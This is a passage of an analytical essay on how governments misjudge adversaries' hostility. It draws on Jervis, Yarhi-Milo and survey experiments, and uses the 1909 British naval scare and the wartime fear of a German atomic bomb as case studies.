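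Although motive led governments to underestimate a danger in these cases, it could also lead them to exaggerate one. In the 1930s the Royal Air Force produced and analysed much of Britain's intelligence on German air power. Jervis argues that the service was predisposed to believe in a powerful German bomber force because its own independence rested on the idea that bombing wins wars. If the German air force existed mainly to support ground troops, as it did, people might ask whether the British one should do the same.

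It is still hard to show that a motive caused a particular decision. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders believed the Americans would fight only a limited war. Jervis thought in 1982 that they may have needed to believe this because they found the American demands intolerable, and he noted that they avoided discussing whether Japan could win. Jervis (1988) adds in *War and Misperception* that Japan's leaders regarded giving up China as close to national extinction, so they might have chosen war even with an accurate view of their chances. Their optimism may therefore have been motivated without causing the attack.

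### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Jervis's hypotheses do not specify which evidence will persuade whom. Yarhi-Milo studied this question using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. She compared three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. According to the capabilities thesis, governments look at changes in the adversary's armed forces, while the behaviour thesis says they look at costly signals such as withdrawing from a foreign war. Her own selective attention thesis predicts that leaders and intelligence agencies will find different evidence credible.

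According to this thesis, leaders rely on their existing beliefs about the adversary, on their theories about what its behaviour reveals, and on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting its leaders. In theory, a meeting should count for little, because even a hostile leader can easily agree to one. Intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons.

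Jimmy Carter's administration was divided as the thesis predicts. Between 1975 and 1980 the Soviet Union intervened to some degree in 26 conflicts. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had distrusted Moscow from the start, and during 1978 he came to see its involvement in Africa as part of a larger design. That February he gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of military capabilities. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were taking opportunities as they arose. He considered even the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 an aberration.

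The invasion did change Carter's mind. He said it had altered his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. It was a costly act, but Yarhi-Milo thinks it also affected him because he took it personally. Six months earlier, he had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna and believed they had reached an understanding. Lebow and Stein argue that Carter exaggerated how much the invasion was aimed at him.

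Personal impressions influenced Ronald Reagan in the opposite direction. He met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. He was impressed when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits. The start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1988 and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections then persuaded Reagan that Soviet aims had changed. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, had far less contact with Soviet leaders. In 1990 he still said that neither the withdrawal nor a treaty on American terms showed that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims.

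Chamberlain relied on personal impressions, much as Reagan did, and was disastrously wrong about Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, Chamberlain told his sister that Hitler seemed a man "who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Some of Chamberlain's ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain changed his mind only when Hitler occupied the Czech lands, which was both a costly act and a personal betrayal.

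American intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions mainly from the military balance in their formal joint judgments, the National Intelligence Estimates, even when they disagreed about what those intentions were. In the available estimates, the agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan revised his. In Britain, the Chiefs of Staff calculated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Hitler went to war in September 1939.

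The American agencies sometimes used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s, which, according to Yarhi-Milo, contributed to their tendency to overstate Soviet hostility.

Her evidence shows what people found persuasive, but she deliberately leaves open whether they judged the adversary correctly. Some of the differences also had institutional causes. In Britain, the Foreign Office handled political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff had less reason to discuss Hitler's aims. All three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because comparable records from the dictatorships are not available.

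### Experiments on judging foreign states

Archives cannot show how Vance would have reacted to Afghanistan if he had started with Brzezinski's beliefs. Experiments come closer, because researchers can give similar people different information about a foreign state. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public, based on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. They tested whether costly signals reassure the people who most need reassurance, and found that those who needed it least were the most likely to change their beliefs. The signals therefore drove opinion further apart.

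Kertzer and colleagues interpret this as motivated scepticism, in which people apply a higher standard to information that conflicts with their general outlook. But the Bayesian objection applies here too, because someone who has long distrusted Iran may sincerely think the concession is a trick. Whatever the cause, a government that makes a substantial concession may persuade only people who already trusted it.

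Whether a signal is hostile or conciliatory also affects how credible people find it. In a survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample of Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not take the removal of even a large part as a credible sign of conciliation.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and found evidence in both countries that ordinary people show the biases behind the security dilemma. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. It helped less than many scholars had assumed, and could backfire when people felt that their own identity or goals were under threat. This may be because people who already think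 a rival is hostile will imagine hostile plans when they consider its point of view. Abbe (2026), in a review of research on culture and judgement in China and the United States, also warns that perspective taking has risks as a remedy for misperception.

Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* tests the assumption, which Jervis's hypotheses do not examine, that strong states should feel safer than weak ones. In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using its weapons against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its nuclear sites. Others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack on the sites had a 10 per cent chance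 of success.

The people who led the stronger country rated the neighbour as more threatening, by about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. The difference was larger among people who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

In May 2024 Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults and added a group who led a much weaker country. People leading the stronger country were more inclined than this group to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their assessment and saw the situation as more urgent. Their support for attacking the neighbour's nuclear sites was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale. Pomeroy attributes these results to gut feeling.

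The effects on perceived threat were small, and feeling powerful may not explain them. The stronger countries also had a much better chance of a successful attack, so participants may have dwelt on the danger because they could remove it, a tendency Jervis had suggested in 1968.

### When suspicion is prudent

Rationalists object that much of this suspicion is sensible. States can hide their intentions, and a government that wrongly trusts an aggressor may not survive to correct its mistake. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, therefore argues that states must assume the worst about one another. Jervis made a milder version of this argument. Immediately after proposing that leaders see too much hostility, he added that correcting the tendency might not leave them better off, because the harm done by wrongly trusting or wrongly suspecting a rival matters as well as the probability of each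 mistake.

Suppose that treating a peaceful rival as hostile costs 2 units, in wasted weapons and worse relations, while treating a hostile rival as peaceful costs 20. If *p* is the probability that the rival is hostile, suspicion is the cheaper policy when

20*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

which means whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A government with ten rivals, each with a 20 per cent chance of being hostile, should arm against all ten. On average it will be right about two of them and wrong about eight. A historian could later count eight false alarms and no missed threats, even though the government had judged every probability correctly.

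This weakens the evidence for Jervis's hypothesis about hostility, which rests on his impression that false alarms outnumber missed threats. The historical record is also a poor sample for comparing the two. As Jervis later pointed out, scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so they know little about how accurately friendly states perceive each other. He also noted that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war.

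However, the calculation works only if the government knows how much harm suspicion does. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) describes how overestimating an adversary's hostility can lead to an arms build-up that provokes a state with no aggressive plans. If the rival's response raises the harm from needless suspicion from 2 units to 10, suspicion is the better policy only when the chance of hostility is above one in three. Arming against rivals with a 20 per cent chance of being hostile would then be a mistake. Prudence may still justify a good deal of suspicion, but a government that cannot see how its weapons look to a rival will use 2 in its calculation when it should use 10.

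Prudent and biased observers should also react differently to evidence. A prudent sceptic should be slow to trust concessions that the rival can easily reverse. This could explain part of the result in *Quick on the Draw*, since troops that leave a border can return to it. But a costly signal should make her less suspicious. If no such signal ever does, her suspicion no longer depends on the rival's behaviour, which suggests bias.

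Jervis recommended that officials decide in advance what would count against their theory. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, did something like this in July 1937. He wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany broke the 1935 agreement limiting its navy. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, after taking Austria and Czechoslovakia. Henderson's test was of little use as a warning because an aggressor could pass it for nearly two years.

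Another sign of bias is that a person's unrelated beliefs all support the same policy. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought giving in would be disastrous tended to think Moscow would back down if Finland refused, while those who thought Finland could safely give in tended to expect war if it refused. How much harm a base would do and whether Stalin was bluffing are largely separate questions, so careful people should often have held one belief that favoured giving in and one that favoured refusing. The pattern suggests that some Finns were avoiding a painful choice, although Jervis thought those who favoured concessions were probably right on both points.

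The most direct way to separate prudence from bias is to change something that should not affect the estimate. Pomeroy does this in experiments that compare strong and weak countries, telling every participant that the chance of attack is 10 per cent. Concern about the harm an attack would do could justify taking that chance seriously, but it gives a strong country no obvious reason to see worse intentions than a weak one does. Historians can look for changes in a government's needs that its rival did not cause. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that before the Crimean War, British views of Russia shifted with Britain's need to see it as threatening or accommodating, and that neither Russian behaviour nor long-standing beliefs could explain the shifts.

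### From the public to officials

Survey participants usually spend a few minutes on a problem that officials study for years. However, *How Attachments to the Nation Shape Beliefs About the World* (2017) observes that beliefs often diverge more as knowledge and stakes increase, and attributes this to motivated reasoning. Yarhi-Milo's cases are consistent with that, since Brzezinski and Vance both had access to excellent information and disagreed about Soviet intentions for years.

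Pomeroy also looked for the effect of power among people closer to government, first using an existing 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators, journalists and business people. Those who thought Russia had become stronger and more influential were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threatening, even after Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party. Pomeroy then analysed 300 volumes of American diplomatic documents from the Cold War (more than 142 million words). Words for foreign threats appeared in contexts more like those of words for American strength than those of words for American weakness.

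These results make it less likely that the experiments' findings apply only to ordinary people, but neither establishes a cause. Russians who believe official accounts of their country's revival may also believe official accounts of its enemies. American officials may have mentioned their country's strength because they were discussing how to respond to a threat.

Officials also work in groups, and Jervis warned that findings about individuals should be applied to organisations only with great care. In a large experiment described by Kertzer, groups judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals did, and changed their view less when they received new information. First impressions may therefore influence a committee even more than they influence an individual. Resolve is different from hostility, however, since a peaceful state may also be determined to defend itself.

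Unlike survey participants, officials also have careers and budgets at stake. Yarhi-Milo found no support for the idea that the leaders she studied simply adopted views that suited their departments. Weinberger and Vance kept defending their assessments long after they left office, when they no longer had a department to protect. This counts against a narrow budgetary motive, but each man had defended his view in public for years and still had a reputation to lose. Yarhi-Milo did find that bureaucratic interests sometimes influenced how the intelligence agencies interpreted Soviet capabilities and intentions.

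## The British naval scare of 1909

In the winter of 1908–9 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, concluded that Germany was secretly building battleships ahead of its published timetable. Britain responded by ordering eight battleships in one year, up from two the year before. An arms manufacturer short of work had been warning about German preparations since 1906, and many people later blamed him for the scare. The Admiralty's surviving papers show fairly well what its officers believed and why.

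### The forecasts for 1912

British policy was to outnumber the next two naval powers combined in modern battleships. By 1909 that meant dreadnoughts, a much larger type of battleship that Britain had begun building in 1905. But the Liberal government had promised to spend less on arms and more on social reform.

Germany set its naval building programme by law, so other navies could estimate its strength years ahead. On the normal timetable it would have nine dreadnoughts in 1911, and the four ships of the 1909 programme would make 13 by the spring of 1912. On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that Germany was building faster than this. According to a cabled report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, he said that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts in 1911 and might complete four more by April 1912. Arthur Balfour,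 the leader of the opposition, gave a much higher figure.

| Basis of the figure | German dreadnoughts in spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| Normal German timetable | 13 |
| Admiralty forecast | 17 |
| Admiralty's worst case | 21 |
| Balfour's claim | 25 |
| Actual total | 10 |

These figures, except for Balfour's claim, come from the historian Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts by then, so 17 German dreadnoughts would have ended its two-power lead and 21 would have put Germany ahead.

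The Sea Lords, the admirals who directed the navy, demanded six new ships, then eight, and threatened to resign together if the cabinet ignored their warnings. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, and Winston Churchill led the resistance. An opposition MP coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and music halls took it up. In March the government asked for four ships immediately, and four more if the fears about Germany proved justified. In July the Commons approved the second four by 290 votes to 98.

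### Mulliner's warnings

H. H. Mulliner was managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made naval guns and the mountings that held and turned them. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account by peace campaigners, reports that Mulliner had invested in a plant for heavy guns, but the Admiralty gave its orders to the larger firms of Vickers and Armstrong, and the plant stood idle.

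He learned about Germany while buying equipment for his own factory. In a letter quoted in Papers Past's *Home News*, he wrote that his engineers had visited German machine makers and found each of them already building the same machines, for orders at least ten times as large as his. In May 1906 he informed the Admiralty by letter that Krupp, the German navy's main supplier of heavy guns, was greatly expanding its works at Essen. He suggested that either Germany would need an immense number of guns or Krupp meant to capture the export trade in arms.

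Mulliner kept up his warnings for three years, and on 3 March 1909 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, received him at Downing Street. Ten days later the government published naval estimates £2.8 million higher than the previous year's. Arming All Sides concludes that the meeting had a profound effect on policy. However, the Sea Lords had signed a statement about the German acceleration on 15 January, and four days later one of them, Sir Alfred Winsloe, gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter. The Admiralty had therefore made its forecast at least six weeks before Mulliner met Asquith.

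He did not profit from the scare for long. In letters to the newspapers, he complained that the Admiralty had ignored him in 1906 and then refused to give his firm contracts until he resigned. The firm received a contract a few days after he left. His replacement was a rear-admiral who had been in charge of the navy's guns.

### Krupp's growth and Germany's intentions

Mulliner was right that Krupp was expanding. Its works at Essen grew by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908. A dreadnought's guns and mountings took longer to make than its hull, so a country that wanted to build many battleships quickly needed more factories like those at Essen.

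But Germany also needed the expanded Krupp works and shipyards to build on time. On 29 March 1909 an MP asked McKenna whether the Admiralty had received any information in the winter of 1907–8 about German preparations to speed up construction. According to Hansard (1909), the official record of Parliament, McKenna replied that the Admiralty had known well that Krupp and the shipyards were expanding. He said they had to expand to carry out the larger programme Germany adopted in 1908, and that the Admiralty had seen no sign that Germany intended to start ships before the dates in that programme.

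Mulliner's supporters tended to treat the two claims as one. That December, a letter in The Spectator, *Lord Cawdor and Mr. Mulliner's Charges* (1909), pointed out that Germany would have needed bigger factories to accelerate, but that having them did not mean it would. The writer added that Krupp's expansion was no secret because the financial press had reported it.

Evidence of early building reached London only in the second half of 1908, and it was partly correct. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted that he had promised shipyards the contracts for two ships of the 1909 programme the previous autumn. He said he had done this to get a better price, and that one yard had begun work early to avoid dismissing its workmen. He still expected delivery three years after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. The Spectator (1909) reported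 that McKenna had publicly counted four ships ordered in advance, two more than Tirpitz admitted.

The forecast of 17 ships by April 1912 also depended on how fast Germany could build. The 13 ships on the normal timetable already included the 1909 programme, so the other four had to come from the 1910 programme. Germany would have 24 months to finish those four if it ordered them in April 1910, or 29 months if it ordered them the previous November. German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, so even with early orders the four would not have been ready before November 1912. Admiral Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, believed that Germany could finish ships in little more than two years.

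McKenna acknowledged more uncertainty than the slogans conveyed. According to Hansard (1910), an opposition MP later read back to him a statement in which he admitted that the government had been wrong to think it knew how fast Germany was building.

### Snyder's theory of concentrated interests

*Myths of Empire* (1991), by the American political scientist Jack Snyder, offers a general explanation of how such fears spread. Its subject is why great powers so often harm themselves by expanding too far. In Snyder's account, the process begins with groups, such as industries, government departments or armed services, that have a narrow interest in armaments, empire or protected trade. Each group gains a great deal from its favoured policy, while the cost is spread across the whole country.

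The £2.8 million increase in the 1909 naval estimates came to roughly one shilling and three pence for each of about 45 million people, which was hardly worth a campaign. Mulliner had more at stake, because a single order could have put his idle plant to work.

Interested groups also tend to know more than anyone else about the threat. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* says that for most people, learning about a distant danger isn't worth the effort, so they rely on those who have already gathered the information. Snyder's *Imperial Temptations* (2003) gives examples from Germany before 1914. The army and navy hid documents that revealed large gaps in their war plans, and civilians lacked the knowledge to criticise what officers said in public. Krupp's directors also subsidised the Navy League, which campaigned for a bigger fleet.

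A group usually cannot get its way alone, so several groups trade support for one another's programmes, which is known as logrolling. They justify the combined policy as necessary for national survival, and political leaders who need the coalition repeat the argument. Over time, many of the people making the argument come to believe it, as does much of the public.

Snyder's theory is mainly about the belief that expansion brings security, and his British case is Victorian, so the 1909 scare tests the theory outside the evidence he used. Robert Kelly's summary in *China & Snyder's “Myths of Empire” (1)* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) also gives a reason to expect a weak result, because early industrialisers such as Britain developed many competing interests, which made it harder for heavy industry and the military to capture the state.

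Mulliner fits the first part of the theory well. He had a large stake in the answer, he had learned about Krupp through his trade, and he presented his warnings as a patriotic duty. Others had a smaller stake. Philip Snowden, a Labour MP, told the Commons in 1914 that it would be impossible to throw a stone at the opposite benches without hitting a shareholder in an arms company.

The rest fits less well, because Mulliner's information was not very exclusive and had little visible effect for more than two years. There is also no sign that he and the Admiralty exchanged support. An Admiralty officer who read Mulliner's 1906 letter noted that confirmation from "an unprejudiced source" was desirable.

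### The Admiralty's own sources

Seligmann used the Admiralty's papers to trace the sources of its information. The Admiralty had known since 1905 that Krupp was expanding. Commander Philip Dumas, the naval attaché in Berlin, visited Essen in 1906 and 1907 and saw the new workshops. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, Slade remarked that the letter only confirmed existing reports.

The evidence of early orders also came from sources other than Mulliner. On 13 October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that two battleships of the 1909 programme had already been assigned to shipyards, and Dumas's successor, Captain Herbert Heath, soon confirmed the report. Heath could not get into some of the yards, so the Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer. In early 1909 Dawson walked across the ice in front of the Schichau yard at Danzig and saw that work had begun on the keel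 of a large battleship, weeks before the official contract date.

Dawson was a senior manager at Vickers, which also stood to gain from new orders. The Admiralty was therefore checking one arms maker's claims partly against another's. Seligmann suggests that officers trusted Dawson because he had served in the navy, though naval service does not rule out bias. But Dawson also reported that a Hamburg yard had laid down no extra warships, which went against Vickers' commercial interest, and Tirpitz later confirmed the early contracts.

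Some historians suspect that the Admiralty did not believe its own warnings. Nicholas Lambert argues that before the war it was less worried about Germany than its public statements implied, and exploited popular fear to get money. Seligmann's best evidence against this comes from documents not meant for the public. Winsloe sent the forecast to a fellow officer he had no obvious reason to deceive, and an internal handbook of January 1913 still listed the two ships as ordered early, long after the political fight was over.

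Seligmann also points to McKenna, a former Treasury minister whom Asquith had appointed to restrain naval spending. McKenna risked his career by demanding eight ships, and Seligmann thinks only the intelligence could have changed his mind. This is less convincing because McKenna seems to have accepted a large programme before the first rumours of early building. Seligmann cites a letter from May 1908, more than two months before those rumours, in which the First Sea Lord, Sir John Fisher, celebrates McKenna's conversion to a big programme. The rumours may still explain why McKenna went from six ships to eight.

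### Where the two readings differ

Seligmann's account explains the timing of the scare much better than the story about Mulliner does. Krupp's expansion caused little alarm for three years, and the crisis began only when officials heard that Germany was using its new capacity early. Seligmann's account also explains why Lloyd George, who dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", lost the argument. The reports had come from naval officers as well as contractors, and he had no way of inspecting a German shipyard.

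It explains less well why the Admiralty's mistakes all made Germany look more dangerous. Seligmann attributes the error about building speed to incomplete information. British visitors saw Krupp's excellent workshops, but not the late design changes or slow deliveries of armour plate that delayed German ships. This is plausible, but it does not explain how the Admiralty judged Germany's intentions, since it already had a more innocent explanation for what Germany was doing. Dumas later recalled telling Fisher in August 1908 that the Germans were bringing work forward to keep men employed during a depression. Fisher's letter to McKenna that month supports this account, since in it he mentioned an extra ship and gave slack work in the dockyards as the reason. Tirpitz offered much the same explanation seven months later, but by then the Admiralty did not believe it.

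Officers also treated the early orders as a secret plan, although a newspaper had reported them. Heath thought the Schichau yard refused him entry in 1909 because it had something to hide, but it had also refused him in August 1908, before he had confirmed any early contract.

Snyder's theory is more useful here if the interested group is the Admiralty rather than Mulliner. The Sea Lords had pressed for higher spending in December 1907, before the question of early building arose, and an alarming reading of the evidence supported what they already wanted. Their sincerity is consistent with the theory, because Snyder expects interested people to believe their own arguments. Fisher fits the theory less well, since he had spent years cutting the naval budget. Nothing in the papers proves that a wish for ships shaped anyone's judgment, and long-standing suspicion of Germany could have produced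 the same errors.

Seligmann thinks prudence is the more likely explanation. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships in advance, so once the Admiralty caught him doing it, officers had reason to doubt his assurances about completion dates. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". This distrust was a reasonable argument for ordering extra ships as insurance, but it did not make the forecast of 17 or 21 German dreadnoughts sound.

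The episode also gave Tirpitz a reason to distrust the British. In 1912 Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, proposed that both countries stop building warships for a year. According to Arming All Sides, Tirpitz dismissed the offer as another dishonest manoeuvre, "like the Mulliner scare".

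## The feared German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

Unlike the Admiralty, which could send an attaché to look at German shipyards, the physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had no such access once war began in September 1939. They guessed at the danger and urged the British and American governments to build a bomb first. Late in 1944, American investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, continued, and nearly all its scientists stayed.

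### Why the fear was reasonable

In 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Splitting releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, and a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, saw the possibility early in 1939. In a 1989 interview (the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*), he recalled reading a German journal article that ended by mentioning military uses. He agonised for months over whether to work on a bomb. After Germany overran Poland that September, he decided he should, because he thought Hitler might not dare to use a bomb if his enemies had one too.

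Germany started first. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* that its research council and army were consulting physicists by April 1939, four months before Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act. Until 1942 the Americans thought they were catching up. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, and according to the Nuclear Museum, many people believed it might be two years ahead. The museum quotes Robert Furman, the Manhattan Project's chief of foreign intelligence, as saying that the whole enterprise "was built on fear" and that many of its scientists were refugees who had studied under the Germans.

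Some physical evidence also supported the fear. In 1940 Germany occupied Norway and gained the world's only large source of heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on ordinary uranium. The New York Review of Books recounts that no one could think of any use for the heavy water Germany was accumulating except a uranium chain reaction.

None of this showed that Germany was building a bomb, but the danger if only Hitler had one was so great that even a one in ten chance justified a large effort to build one first. The Allies were also roughly right about German physics. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) find in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that reactor research on the two sides ran roughly in parallel until the middle of 1942. The Allies' mistake was to assume that the German state would make full use of its physicists, much as the Admiralty had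 assumed that Germany would use its new shipyards to build ships early.

### What Germany was doing

The German army took over the research when war broke out and put a low-ranking civilian physicist in charge. The whole programme cost about 10 million marks, while Germany spent 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium, from the common form took about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and workers. Plutonium formed slowly from uranium in a running reactor. German physicists could have worked out from an American article of June 1940 that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. But Popp and colleagues show that an army report of February 1942, which drew on 140 secret papers, praised the new explosive in its introduction and described no work on it.

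No one in Germany had worked out how a bomb would function. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done this in a few days in early 1940. Their memorandum explained that a bomb needed nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. It gave the British government a basis for action, but German officials never received anything comparable.

In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German army received orders to drop research that would not produce results in time. It handed the uranium work back to the civilian research council early in 1942. By June, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, had decided that a bomb was out of reach, and only a small reactor programme remained. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb about two months before the Manhattan Project formally began.

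Historians disagree about whether German scientists ever seriously tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, argues that they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody had started a weapons programme that could fail. The evidence about the missing bomb physics favours their view, since thinking about how a bomb explodes needs no scarce materials.

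Popp and colleagues estimate that a determined German effort begun by mid-1940 had a small chance of producing a few plutonium bombs in 1944. Park and colleagues are more pessimistic. They modelled Heisenberg's last reactor, of April 1945, and calculated that each generation of neutrons was only 94 per cent as large as the one before, so the reaction died out. To sustain it, he would have needed about twice the uranium and more than twice the heavy water, which was more than Germany had. But the programme had been neglected, and a government that wanted a bomb in 1940 might have built up larger stocks.

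When Germany's captured scientists heard about Hiroshima, they didn't believe it. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) quotes secret British recordings in which Heisenberg suggests that "some dilettante in America" had fooled the authorities.

### How little the Allies looked

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how American scientists set up an informal intelligence effort in 1942, relying on contacts in Europe, and collected almost nothing useful. In the summer of 1943 the government put General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, in charge of all atomic intelligence. By then the United States had begun building its huge uranium and plutonium plants.

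Some evidence was available in libraries. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the German literature from the first few years of the war and concluded that there was "no crash program". In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, reported that recent papers mostly concerned minor matters. Soviet scientists drew a similar conclusion from the fact that Heisenberg had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn’t Needed* (2018), a popular account, adds that by the summer of 1942 the British knew from a Norwegian informant that the heavy water was going to just two addresses, one of them purely academic, but did not tell the Americans.

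Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically. When Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, examined one revealing paper in March 1944, he warned that it might show "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance". His warning was fair, because a government hiding a bomb project might well publish harmless physics. The journals should still have somewhat lowered the estimated likelihood of a German bomb, even though they could not have ruled one out, and reading them would have taken very little effort.

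Stronger evidence came from Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists personally. Clues in France and the Netherlands led him to the university at Strasbourg, which Allied troops entered in November 1944. According to HistoryNet, the captured scientists would not talk, but they had left a large collection of papers. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

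The news spread slowly and unevenly. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Groves's biographer Stan Norris dates Groves's own conviction to the end of November or beginning of December, and says that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Even within Alsos, the astronomer Gerard Kuiper worried in a letter of 13 March 1945 that Germany might still win if it developed "certain high explosives" in time, by which he probably meant nuclear ones. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) reproduces the letter.

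### Rotblat leaves and the project goes on

Rotblat had joined Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team led by James Chadwick. He soon began to doubt that Germany could build a bomb, because he could see how much effort the Americans needed, even with their industry safe from bombing. But he stayed for most of the year in case the Germans had found a shortcut. Chadwick sometimes passed him alarming intelligence. On one visit he said that Germany was putting up strange structures on the French coast, perhaps to fire radioactive material at London. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of it to do serious harm.

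By Rotblat's account, Chadwick told him in October that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes how security officers then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the file was largely invented, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

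The project did not slow down. Its second and third plutonium reactors started up in December 1944 and February 1945, and its largest uranium plant began processing in January. Germany surrendered on 8 May, and the first test followed about ten weeks later. On 30 July, a week before Hiroshima, Groves expected to have about a dozen bombs by the end of the year.

Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Most often, they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

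Robert Wilson, who led the group Rotblat worked in, spoke about his conscience decades later in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*. But as *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* notes, Wilson had stayed until the bombs were finished.

### Fresh justifications or sound reasons

The scientists' new reasons may have come from motivated reasoning. People who had given years to a difficult problem wanted to finish it, and once the German threat had gone, they needed another justification. Kunda's work suggests that they would have found one easily and sincerely believed it. The argument about Japan is a likely example, because it changed the purpose of the bomb. Rotblat had wanted to deter a German bomb, which did not require using an Allied one. American intelligence had dismissed Japan as an atomic threat, so there was no Japanese bomb to deter, and an Allied bomb could help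 only if the United States used it or threatened to.

However, the government already had reasons that did not depend on Germany. The United States had been fighting Japan since December 1941, before most of the spending began. Groves may also have had the Soviet Union in mind well before Strasbourg. Rotblat says that Groves remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviets. If so, Groves did not need a new justification that December.

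The Soviet threat was real, and after the war American experts underestimated it. They thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The Manhattan Project had itself helped the Soviet program. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that uses the case to caution against assuming a race with China to build artificial general intelligence, argues that the Soviets caught up so quickly only because they had spied on the project.

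The work was also well advanced. Suppose a weapon is worth $1 billion to a government and costs $2 billion to build. It is not worth starting, but once the government has spent $1.5 billion, finishing costs only another $0.5 billion and is worthwhile. An unbiased government could therefore complete a project that it would not have begun. This argument depends on what the weapon is still worth, not on the money already spent. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project's cost and complexity left no question of stopping, but this is a better explanation of why work continued than a justification for continuing it.

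These reasons are enough to explain why the government carried on, but they don't explain why the scientists who had joined only because of Germany stayed. Until May 1945, many of them may not have known that the German bomb did not exist, so their staying through the winter is weak evidence of their motives. Their conduct in the ten weeks between Germany's surrender and the test is better evidence, because by then everyone knew that Hitler had been defeated.

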